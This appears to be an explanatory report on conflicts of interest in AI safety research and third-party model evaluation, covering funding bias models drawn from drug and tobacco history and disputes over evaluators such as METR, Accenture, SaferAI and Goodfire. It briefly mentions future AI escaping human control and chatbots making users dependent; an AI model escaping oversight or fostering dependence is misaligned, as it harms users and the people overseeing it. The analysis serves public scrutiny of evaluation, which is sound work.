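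Alexander thinks all three are clearly false. His main argument is that experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. He also mentions Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both campaigned about the danger since 2023. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he is not a complete outsider, but he had less to gain from warnings after he left.

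The companies' leaders also expressed these fears before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

This is strong evidence that the leaders did not invent their fears to sell products, but weaker evidence about what they choose to emphasise now. A sincere person can repeat a belief more often when doing so is profitable, and keep quiet about it when it would lose them money. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held" but that companies facing cheaper competitors also have commercial reasons to express them. Kristy Loke, a researcher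 at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies called for slower development just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices.

The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in the same months may also explain the timing Loke points to, since they would have alarmed anyone already worried about AI. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which the danger grew while the companies' commercial position improved, or the reverse.

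Companies' treatment of their own staff also fits badly with the theory that warnings are marketing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a company trying to spread fear would not discourage its employees from discussing extinction. He says current staff at AI companies hold back mainly because of cultural pressure and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He offers little evidence of how common this is, and some staff do speak out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports his estimate and says his colleague Samuel Marks named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep going.

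Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard it is to tell exaggeration from understatement, because the judgment depends on how dangerous the reader already believes AI to be. Nearly a third of its 335 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies commonly list every risk they can think of before selling shares, partly because investors may sue over one that was left out, though a cynic could read Anthropic's list as an advertisement for the power of Claude. Mowshowitz, who thinks that AI may well kill everyone, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger a good deal to sound like a normal company.

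General warnings about AI and findings about a particular product can affect a company's business differently. A warning that some future system could escape human control does not give customers a reason to stop using today's chatbot, and it may attract people who want to work on the problem. A finding that today's chatbot has made thousands of its users dependent on it could lead to lawsuits, new features that reduce use and a lower share price. A company could therefore exaggerate the general danger and understate the specific one. Alexander's evidence concerns only the general danger.

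Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic has focused on possible future catastrophes and given too little attention to harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She also thinks the company used a "veneer of safety" as marketing.

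Money may not be the main cause of that emphasis. Strauss and colleagues attribute it partly to a philosophy of existential risk that many researchers held before the companies became rich, and that also spread to universities. Researchers who believe that AI could kill everyone have a good reason to study that possibility rather than chatbot errors, whoever employs them. This choice fits both their convictions and their employer's interests, so readers cannot tell from the published papers which of the two decided it. Records of the studies a company's staff proposed, and of those the company refused to fund or release, would be much more informative, but no frontier company seems to publish them.

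## How a body of research can be biased when no author is

Authors at least know when managers soften a draft or block a paper. A company can also change what a whole field seems to have found without altering or blocking any paper, by choosing which honest researchers to fund or which genuine results to circulate. Philosophers of science have modeled both kinds of selection mathematically, starting from the histories of heart drugs and tobacco.

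### Funding researchers whose methods suit the company

Suppose researchers test AI models for dangerous behaviour in one of two ways. Some recruit experts who spend weeks trying to break a model's safeguards, and these researchers find a problem in 60 percent of their studies. Others put a fixed list of questions to the model, which is much cheaper, and find a problem in 20 percent of theirs. Both groups sincerely prefer their own method. If each group publishes 50 studies, the first will report a problem in 30 and the second in 10, or 40 percent overall.

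Now a company starts funding fixed-question testing. Researchers who already work that way hire more students, and a few years later the field publishes 80 fixed-question studies for every 20 by experts. The fixed-question studies find 16 problems and the expert studies find 12, so the overall rate has fallen to 28 percent. The AI models are no safer, and nobody has altered a result. The grants pay for students and computing time, so every author can truthfully declare that she has no personal financial interest in her results.

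In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) call this process industrial selection and illustrate it with a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test whether these drugs prevented heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years, and Lown warned that the drugs could make some patients worse. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat, which took days or weeks.

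Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept using the quicker method published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the default even among cardiologists without industry funding. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

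Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after the companies paid for his work, so Holman and Bruner do not think that money corrupted him. But Winkle's cancelled contracts would have shown his colleagues that they could lose contracts if they changed their minds, which is an individual conflict of interest. Because the history alone is not enough to separate the two explanations, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding cannot directly affect anyone's beliefs.

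In the simulation, 20 researchers choose between giving patients a drug and giving them nothing. Half the patients recover without the drug, and 45 percent recover with it. Each researcher's method distorts these rates by a random amount, up or down. In every round, each researcher tests the option she thinks is better, usually 50 to 100 times, and shares the results with her contacts. They all then update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there. The more tests a researcher runs, the more likely newcomers are to copy her.

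A company then pays for 20 extra tests per round by every researcher whose method puts the drug's success rate above 48 percent. The community settled on the right answer less often with this funding, and even less often with 100 extra tests. The funding had no effect when everyone used the same accurate method, because the company had nobody to select.

Public money can add to the problem. Suppose a government agency supports anyone who runs at least 75 tests a round. A researcher who can run only 60 on her own doesn't qualify, but 20 company-funded tests bring her to 80, and she then receives both grants. In the simulations, the community did better when the agency didn't count company-funded tests. To exclude them, the agency has to know which tests the company paid for. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) point out in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* that Holman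 and Bruner simply assume it does. Real disclosures have serious gaps.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object mainly that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance which methods will favour it. In their own model, the company starts without this knowledge and learns by trial and error which of 100 scientists produce results it likes. They expected this change to weaken the company's influence, but the company could still pull the field towards the wrong conclusion, especially when scientists' methods differed widely. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made this harder but didn't always prevent it.

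### Choosing which genuine results people see

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled a strategy that American cigarette companies adopted in the 1950s. The companies paid for studies and published only the ones that suited them ("biased production" in the paper's terms). They also publicised convenient findings by independent scientists ("selective sharing"). In 1954 the industry's research committee sent a pamphlet of favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. Bruner also helped build the model of industrial selection, and O'Connor co-wrote the philosophers' letter on disclosure.

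A hypothetical example shows how biased production works. An AI company commissions 20 studies of its model from contractors whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. Eight of the studies find a problem. The company publishes the 12 that don't and only two of the eight that do, so readers see problems in two of 14 studies, or 14 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent. Every published paper is accurate, and its authors can truthfully say that they had no stake in the result. Publishing the two unfavorable results also makes the company look candid. If readers knew that it had commissioned 20 studies, they could at least work out that the true rate was between 10 and 40 percent.

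Selective sharing works even when the company had no part in the studies. In Weatherall and colleagues' simulation, scientists test a new treatment that works 55 percent of the time, but they can't rule out that it works only 45 percent of the time. Policy makers start out sceptical and run no studies themselves. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every study in which the treatment failed more often than it worked.

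Suppose 20 scientists each try the treatment on ten patients. On average, they will together see 110 successes and 90 failures. Because the two possible success rates are equally far from 50%, only the difference between successes and failures affects what a policy maker should believe. A policy maker who hears from ten of the scientists can expect to learn of ten more successes than failures, which moves him towards the truth.

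But in about 26 percent of studies this small, the treatment will fail more often than it works, just by chance. The propagandist therefore has about five misleading studies to pass on, with an average of three more failures than successes in each, or about 16 in all. The policy maker ends the round having seen six more failures than successes, so his belief moves away from the truth, although all the patients were real and no scientist did anything wrong. If he had heard from all 20 scientists, their 20 extra successes would have outweighed the propagandist's 16 extra failures.

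This policy maker counts some studies twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues ruled out double counting, the propagandist became less effective but the overall pattern was similar. In many of their simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

Larger studies protect policy makers because they are less likely to point the wrong way. About 13 percent of studies with 100 patients would do so, compared with fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients. A company that runs its own studies therefore benefits most from making them as small as possible. In the extreme case, it could run 1,000 studies with one patient each and publish only the failures.

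Journalists can cause a milder version of the same distortion without meaning to. In another simulation, a reporter always covered one study on each side of the question for balance. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the reporter covered all the studies, and often more slowly than when he chose two at random.

The simulations show that these mechanisms can mislead people who reason well. Determining whether they have done so in a particular field requires evidence from that field.

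### The evidence from drug trials

Medicine has the most evidence. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, company-sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
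| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The row on harms is the closest to AI safety research, but it has the weakest evidence. It rests on four papers of very low quality, and its interval includes 1, so sponsorship may make no difference to what studies report about harms.

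Company-sponsored studies did at least as well as other studies on the usual measures of quality. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, kept track of patients or chose which outcomes to report. Company-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and researchers from knowing who received the drug. They concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks do not explain.

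Industrial selection and biased production would both produce this pattern, because they leave each study sound. Choices that the checks miss, such as comparing a drug with an unsuitable dose of its rival, would produce it too. A more innocent explanation is that companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect to work, in which case the favourable results could be accurate. But conclusions that don't match a study's own results are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that some authors, or the sponsors who edited their papers, favoured the product.

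The effect does not always favour the sponsor. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs reported larger benefits when industry had not sponsored them. It also found that authors with industry money nevertheless drew favourable conclusions in 18 of 19 studies, compared with 21 of 28 for other authors. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know whether a drug works, while an academic may gain more from a striking result. An AI company's private tests may be more accurate than its publications for the same reason.

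### What disclosures reveal when someone adds them up

Declarations of personal interests cannot expose either mechanism, since the authors may have nothing to declare. Statements about who paid for a study and where its authors work are more useful if someone compares them across many papers. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials name their funders, so analysts can divide the trials cleanly by funder and compare the outcomes. The papers that Lundh and colleagues reviewed covered more than 8,000 trials, and nobody could have seen the pattern in a single trial.

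Authors' affiliations can be informative too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 91.5 percent of trials with a company employee among the authors and in 78.8 percent of the rest. Because all of these trials had some industry funding, the comparison doesn't measure how often independent trials would have reached the same results.

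The same method would work on the AI testing example. Suppose the company paid for 60 of the 80 fixed-question studies. Of those 60 studies, 12 find a problem (20 percent), compared with 16 of the 40 studies without company money (40 percent). Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about three times in a hundred, so an outsider who had read all 100 funding statements would have good reason to investigate.

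Now suppose half of the company-funded papers don't mention the funding. The outsider would count those 30 papers as independent, and the rate among apparently independent papers would drop to 31 percent. Chance would produce the remaining gap about a quarter of the time. Undeclared funding, which is common in social media research, can therefore hide bias in the whole literature as well as mislead readers of each paper.

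An analyst who finds a gap between company-funded and independent studies still has to explain it. Among the studies that used fixed questions, those with and without company money both found problems 20 percent of the time. If she compared only studies that used the same method, she would conclude that funding made no difference. She would also have to compare which methods the studies used, because all of the company-funded studies used fixed questions and only half of the others did. If company-funded studies found fewer problems even with the same method, she would have more reason to suspect pressure on the authors or missing papers.

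Comparing studies by affiliation or funding can also reveal that a company has held back results, if independent researchers have studied the same model. They would find problems in about 40 percent of their studies, compared with 14 percent of the company's published studies. The comparison would not show what the six missing studies had found. If outsiders cannot test a model, there is no independent rate to compare with.

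A body of research can be suspect because it reports no failures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) discuss a paper by Facebook employees that reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several important accounts. Facebook had fought hate speech since its early years and had probably tried other measures, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published research by the company on one that had failed or backfired.

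Funding statements don't help against selective sharing, because the studies a company shares are independent. Policy makers need someone to review the rest of the literature.

### Whether AI safety research fits the models

Nobody seems to have tested either model on AI safety research. Industrial selection requires researchers who use different methods, a system that rewards productivity, and a funder that can choose among them. Safety researchers have no agreed way to test for many dangers, and the cheapest tests are often not the most demanding. Company grants, computing credits and early access to models can also help a researcher publish more, which makes it easier to win other grants and attract students.

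An AI company's choice of which methods to fund is harder to predict. A drug company wants trials to show that its drug works, but an AI company has reasons to find some problems before its customers do. It might pay for demanding tests of a fault it can fix and avoid demanding tests of one that would delay a launch. Foundations can select researchers too. If a foundation that was convinced AI is dangerous funded studies using expert attacks until they outnumbered studies using fixed questions by 80 to 20, the overall rate in the example would rise to 52 percent, again without anyone altering a result.

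Selective sharing depends on small studies that mislead by chance. This is less of a problem for automated tests, because a researcher can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon. Studies with human participants, such as a study of whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it, are slower and usually smaller, so a company has more misleading results to choose from. But repeating a test doesn't remove differences between methods. If one set of questions is too easy, asking it 10,000 times gives a precise but inaccurate result, which a company can cite in good faith.

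In both models, researchers keep studying the same question until they agree. AI companies replace their systems within months, so a misleading literature about one system has less time to do harm. But research methods outlast the systems, and researchers may carry a weak test over from one system to the next. Cardiologists eventually discovered their mistake by counting deaths. Researchers who study rare catastrophes have no such count for checking their methods.

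The simulated policy makers also take every result at face value, whereas readers of a system card know that the company wrote it. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people could adjust for filtered evidence, but warn that some ways of adjusting that seem sensible leave a community permanently divided. A reader who dismisses everything a company publishes would also dismiss its accurate reports of danger.

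### Whether company money adds research

The worked example assumed that company-funded studies replaced others. The result would differ if the company instead paid for 60 fixed-question studies that nobody would otherwise have done.

| Situation | Expert studies | Fixed-question studies | Problems found | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40% |
| Company-funded studies replace others | 20 | 80 | 28 | 28% |
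| Company-funded studies are additional | 50 | 110 | 52 | 32.5% |

If company-funded studies add to the other studies, the overall rate still falls, but researchers find 12 more problems than they would have without the funding. Developers can fix those problems, and a reader who looks at each method separately loses no information. If company-funded studies replace other studies, researchers find 12 fewer problems, and readers can't identify the missed problems by reading the research more carefully.

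Additional funding can still cause harm over time. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, company grants don't reduce the number of tests anyone runs, but the community becomes less accurate because newcomers copy the researchers who publish most. A fixed-question researcher with a large grant might train ten students while an expert tester trains two, which would make expert studies a smaller share of the field.

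Company money can also pay for work that corrects an earlier error. Many industry-funded cardiologists helped lead the trial that exposed the danger of the heart drugs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, severe critics of technology companies, accept that working with them can give academics data they could not otherwise obtain, and don't want to ban such collaboration. They also describe the drawbacks of a joint project between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election. The two academics who led it already had ties to the company, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project may have added research that no university could have done alone, but only within limits that Meta accepted.

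To measure how much research a company's money adds, someone could follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed its safety grants. The grants added little if the unsuccessful applicants published much the same studies with other money, and a great deal if they gave up the subject. Even in that second case, it would still matter which methods the successful applicants taught their students.

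## Where outside evaluators depend on the companies they assess

Outside evaluators often need a company's unreleased models to do their work, and only the company can supply them. An academic who loses a company's grant, by contrast, can look for money elsewhere. In September 2026, executives of six large technology companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The promise helps the public only if the evaluator can deliver an unwelcome report without jeopardizing its future work.

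### Money, jobs and access

Suppose three people at an evaluator find that a new model gives dangerous help in 9 of 60 trials, and they have to decide whether to call this "a serious weakness" or "room for improvement". One knows that the company's contract with the evaluator is up for renewal in the spring. Another has a job interview at the company next month. The third wants only to test the company's next model. Without the company asking for anything, all three can find honest reasons to prefer the milder phrase, because sixty trials are not many and the testers were more skilled than most criminals.

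A paid contract with the company being assessed would create a conflict of interest for whoever wrote the evaluator's report. A job interview there would create one only for the person interviewing, whom the evaluator could take off the project. Access to the company's models is harder to give up than contracts or job prospects. An evaluator can refuse the company's money, and its staff can promise not to work there, but it cannot test a model without access to it.

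### When the company pays

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside it as embedded evaluators, outside evaluators with continuing access close to an employee's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

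An evaluator paid by the company it assesses has to think about the next contract, and the company can replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, perhaps without intending to. Managers might drop a firm they found "difficult" and keep one they found "constructive", and after a few years the most experienced evaluators would be the ones that companies liked working with. Holman and Bruner describe a similar process among heart researchers, which they call industrial selection. If companies paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, no single company could replace a strict evaluator, although the fund would still depend on the industry.

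Accenture has a second interest because it also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt the company's AI tools, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Suppose the evaluation brings in $5 million a year and the adoption work $100 million. Even if somebody else paid for the evaluation, Accenture's partners would know that a damning report might put customers off a product they help to sell. Accenture answered NPR's questions by pointing to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention the potential conflict.

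Companies paid for outside testing before anyone proposed embedded evaluators. Haize Labs helped test OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its chief executive, Leonard Tang, told Sherwood News that the field needed a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". He also said that OpenAI had paid Haize Labs for the work. Because Haize Labs builds no frontier models, it has less reason than OpenAI to hide problems, but it still has an interest in keeping OpenAI as a client.

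### The dispute over METR's donors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) takes no fees from AI companies, yet the most prominent dispute about an evaluator's money has been about METR. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, and named METR as an example. Two days later, in a post on X, Kevin Bass (kevinnbass, 2026) called for a congressional investigation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported nearly 5 million views of the post but did not check its claims.

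Bass argued that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had put Anthropic shares now worth more than $7.7 billion into the Good Ventures Foundation, where they made up most of the portfolio. He said the foundation funds most of the organisations around METR. He concluded that METR could not risk hurting Anthropic and was in effect "on Anthropic's payroll". His argument combines a claim about who owns shares, a claim about who funds METR and an inference about how METR behaves.

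The claim about ownership is largely right. Protos cites Forbes, which reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into an unnamed non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at up to 0.8 percent of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8 percent is about $7.7 billion. Bass gave that figure as the stake's minimum value, but it is the maximum at that valuation because Forbes gave 0.8 percent as an upper limit.

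It is unclear whether Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but does not name Anthropic, because it lists private holdings under generic categories. If the filing valued the shares at $500 million and the other holdings have kept their value, the foundation would now have $17.3 billion in assets, about 45 percent of it in Anthropic. Bass could still be right if the other holdings have lost value.

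Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his and his wife's foundation and brought them "no personal benefit". But Bass had objected that the foundation's grantees profit when Anthropic grows, and they have that interest because the shares were given to the foundation. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants and gets most of its money from Good Ventures. He wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. That is compatible with Bass's account, which named Good Ventures, a legally separate organisation. A commenter replied to Berger that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president.

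The claim about funding is much weaker. METR lists many of its donors on its website, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them. The list includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, which gave METR its first large-scale funding. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, says METR deliberately moved away from Coefficient Giving's money. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2022, while METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

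METR's list does not rule out money from Moskovitz, because it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which mix gifts from several donors. It also mentions recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn backs. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is an Anthropic investor, though not the one Bass accused. He led a $124 million investment in the company in 2021.

According to METR's conflict policy, as Protos quotes it, METR has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company and "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. That seems sensible, but on its face the rule doesn't cover investors, who may own far more of a company than most of its staff do.

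Bass's inference about behaviour does not follow even if he is right about the money. If Good Ventures held the full $7.7 billion, gave away 5 percent of it each year and passed 1 percent of that to METR, METR would receive about $3.9 million a year from Anthropic's shares. If a harsh report then lowered the share price by 5 percent, METR would lose about $190,000 a year, less than a third of one percent of the commitments it raised in those six months. An angry funder who cancelled the grant would do METR far more harm. But Bass offers no evidence that any funder has threatened this, and a foundation that pays for evaluations because it fears AI might be disappointed by a lenient one.

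Bass also argued that the same money pays for alarm about AI, and that this alarm makes Anthropic's models sound powerful and METR's work sound necessary. His example was the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Coefficient Giving has recorded two awards to the centre totalling $3.7 million. The centre acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 and says that donors don't control its reporting. This addition makes the theory hard to disprove, because a mild METR report would protect the shares and a frightening one would advertise the product. A testable version would have to predict something narrower, for instance that METR is alarming about AI in general but easier on Anthropic than on its rivals.

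### Investors behind other evaluators

SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, has a more direct tie to Anthropic than METR does. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder and an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on technical projects, including the method behind the ratings. SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

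SaferAI assesses twelve companies on 65 criteria, and Anthropic consistently comes first. It has repeatedly downgraded Anthropic, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. The downgrades make deliberate favouritism unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the method is unbiased, because a scheme that gave too much weight to Anthropic's strengths could lower every company's score and still rank Anthropic first. Readers could check this by changing the weights and seeing whether Anthropic stays first. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats the funding arrangement as a problem regardless of the scores, as it would be in medicine if an early investor in a drug company paid for the institute that tests its drugs.

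The article's broader criticism is that a few donors fund most of the field. It estimates that Coefficient Giving directs 30 to 40 percent of tracked funding for AI safety research. That estimate is shaky because the article describes the underlying $336 million first as safety grants since 2017 and later as grants to every cause since 2011. Its account of Redwood Research is more reliable. Redwood, a non-profit that tests safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, against expenses of $2.9 million. Tax filings often show a multi-year grant all at once, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that a donor lost interest. Even so, staff at an organisation with accounts like these know that it depends on a few donors.

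Investors can also give an evaluator a reason to be harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. If Anthropic still holds its stake, a report that damaged OpenAI could benefit one of Goodfire's owners. Goodfire also has a reason to be gentle, since it depends on OpenAI for access. These two interests may not cancel out, and a reader who knew about both would not know which way to adjust. The public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

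Readers of these reports could have looked up who invested in the evaluator, but they could not have found out who paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced it in November 2024 without telling the public that OpenAI had funded it. A month later OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of the problems, while earlier models had solved hardly any. In January 2025, after complaints, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch AI should have pressed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

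OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them, and that it was holding back a set OpenAI had not seen. Companies use results on mathematical benchmarks to argue about how fast their models are improving, although these benchmarks are not safety tests. Disclosure would have been useful, but the contract restricted it. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent, well under half of OpenAI's figure. The gap may come from differences in the model, the computing power and the selection of problems. Epoch AI still published the lower score despite OpenAI's funding.

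### Job talks and friendships

The clearest example of a conflict of interest over future employment is in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's disclosure. METR could still answer "No" on AEF-1, the voluntary checklist it filled in, because the question covers only evaluators who currently work for the company or its direct competitors.

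Suppose a person in that position earns $300,000 at a non-profit and could earn $850,000 at the company. If a blunt report would lower her chance of getting the job from 50 to 40 percent, writing it costs her an expected $55,000 a year. She may never think of it in those terms, and a company might prefer to hire someone who had found real faults in its work. Still, if she were a federal employee in job talks with the company, US law would require her to recuse herself from the assessment.

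METR deserves credit for publishing the fact, and it has a good test for such cases. METR's policy is that staff should ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman, 2026). For an evaluator in job talks with the company, the answer is probably yes, unless she had only a small part in the work.

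Past jobs are more common. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of persuasion and is listed as a contributor in the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a mental health report covering the same model for the evaluator Transluce. Bak-Coleman also mentions Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a risk report that assessed OpenAI. The report's checklist does not include his recent employment at OpenAI. Readers might want to know about that job, but few would expect it to make him lenient, since he compared his old team to an advocacy arm when he left.

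Another critique of METR centres on friendships between evaluators and company staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says plainly that it is not, and focuses much more on METR's people and powers than on Moskovitz's shares. Gyges starts from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that if METR's staff had to meet that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

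The practical argument for keeping these evaluators is that few people could replace them. Robin Bloomfield, founder of a British consultancy that assesses the safety of critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will usually have met during their careers. The head of another non-profit estimated that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. A rule against assessing a partner, a housemate or a recent manager would exclude far fewer people than a ban on assessing friends, but it would not address METR's shared offices.

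Gyges makes two other objections, that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The objection about revocable authority would apply even if METR's staff had no personal ties to Anthropic's and its funding raised no concerns.

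### What access is worth

An unpaid evaluator such as METR can still depend on the companies it assesses. Testing unreleased models lets METR publish results that nobody else can obtain, which presumably helps it attract donors and researchers. Companies also give it large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using their models. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR wrote that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

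Access can also influence evaluators who care only about the public. Suppose an evaluator expects to test a company's next ten models and believes that each test makes a disaster slightly less likely. If publishing a harsh sentence has a 20 percent chance of ending the relationship, she would lose two future tests on average by publishing it. She might cut the sentence for the public's sake, and she might be right to. She would have no money at stake and nothing to declare. But if every evaluator reasons this way, all their reports will be milder.

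One evaluator told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). He attributed short testing periods and limited access to the models to this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement and now runs a non-profit, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". In his view, evaluators can only choose which terms they can accept with dignity.

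SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, had agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and still got only four. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, said that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

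Short deadlines can make a report milder even if the evaluators are willing to criticize the company. If testers have a one in ten chance each day of finding a dangerous flaw in a model, they have about a 34 percent chance of finding it within four days and about an 88 percent chance within 20. A company that limits testing time can therefore get a more reassuring report without reviewing a draft. Evaluators can help readers allow for this by publishing how much time they had, as SecureBio did, but they can't say what they would have found with more time.

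Companies may also control what an evaluator can publish. For its assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

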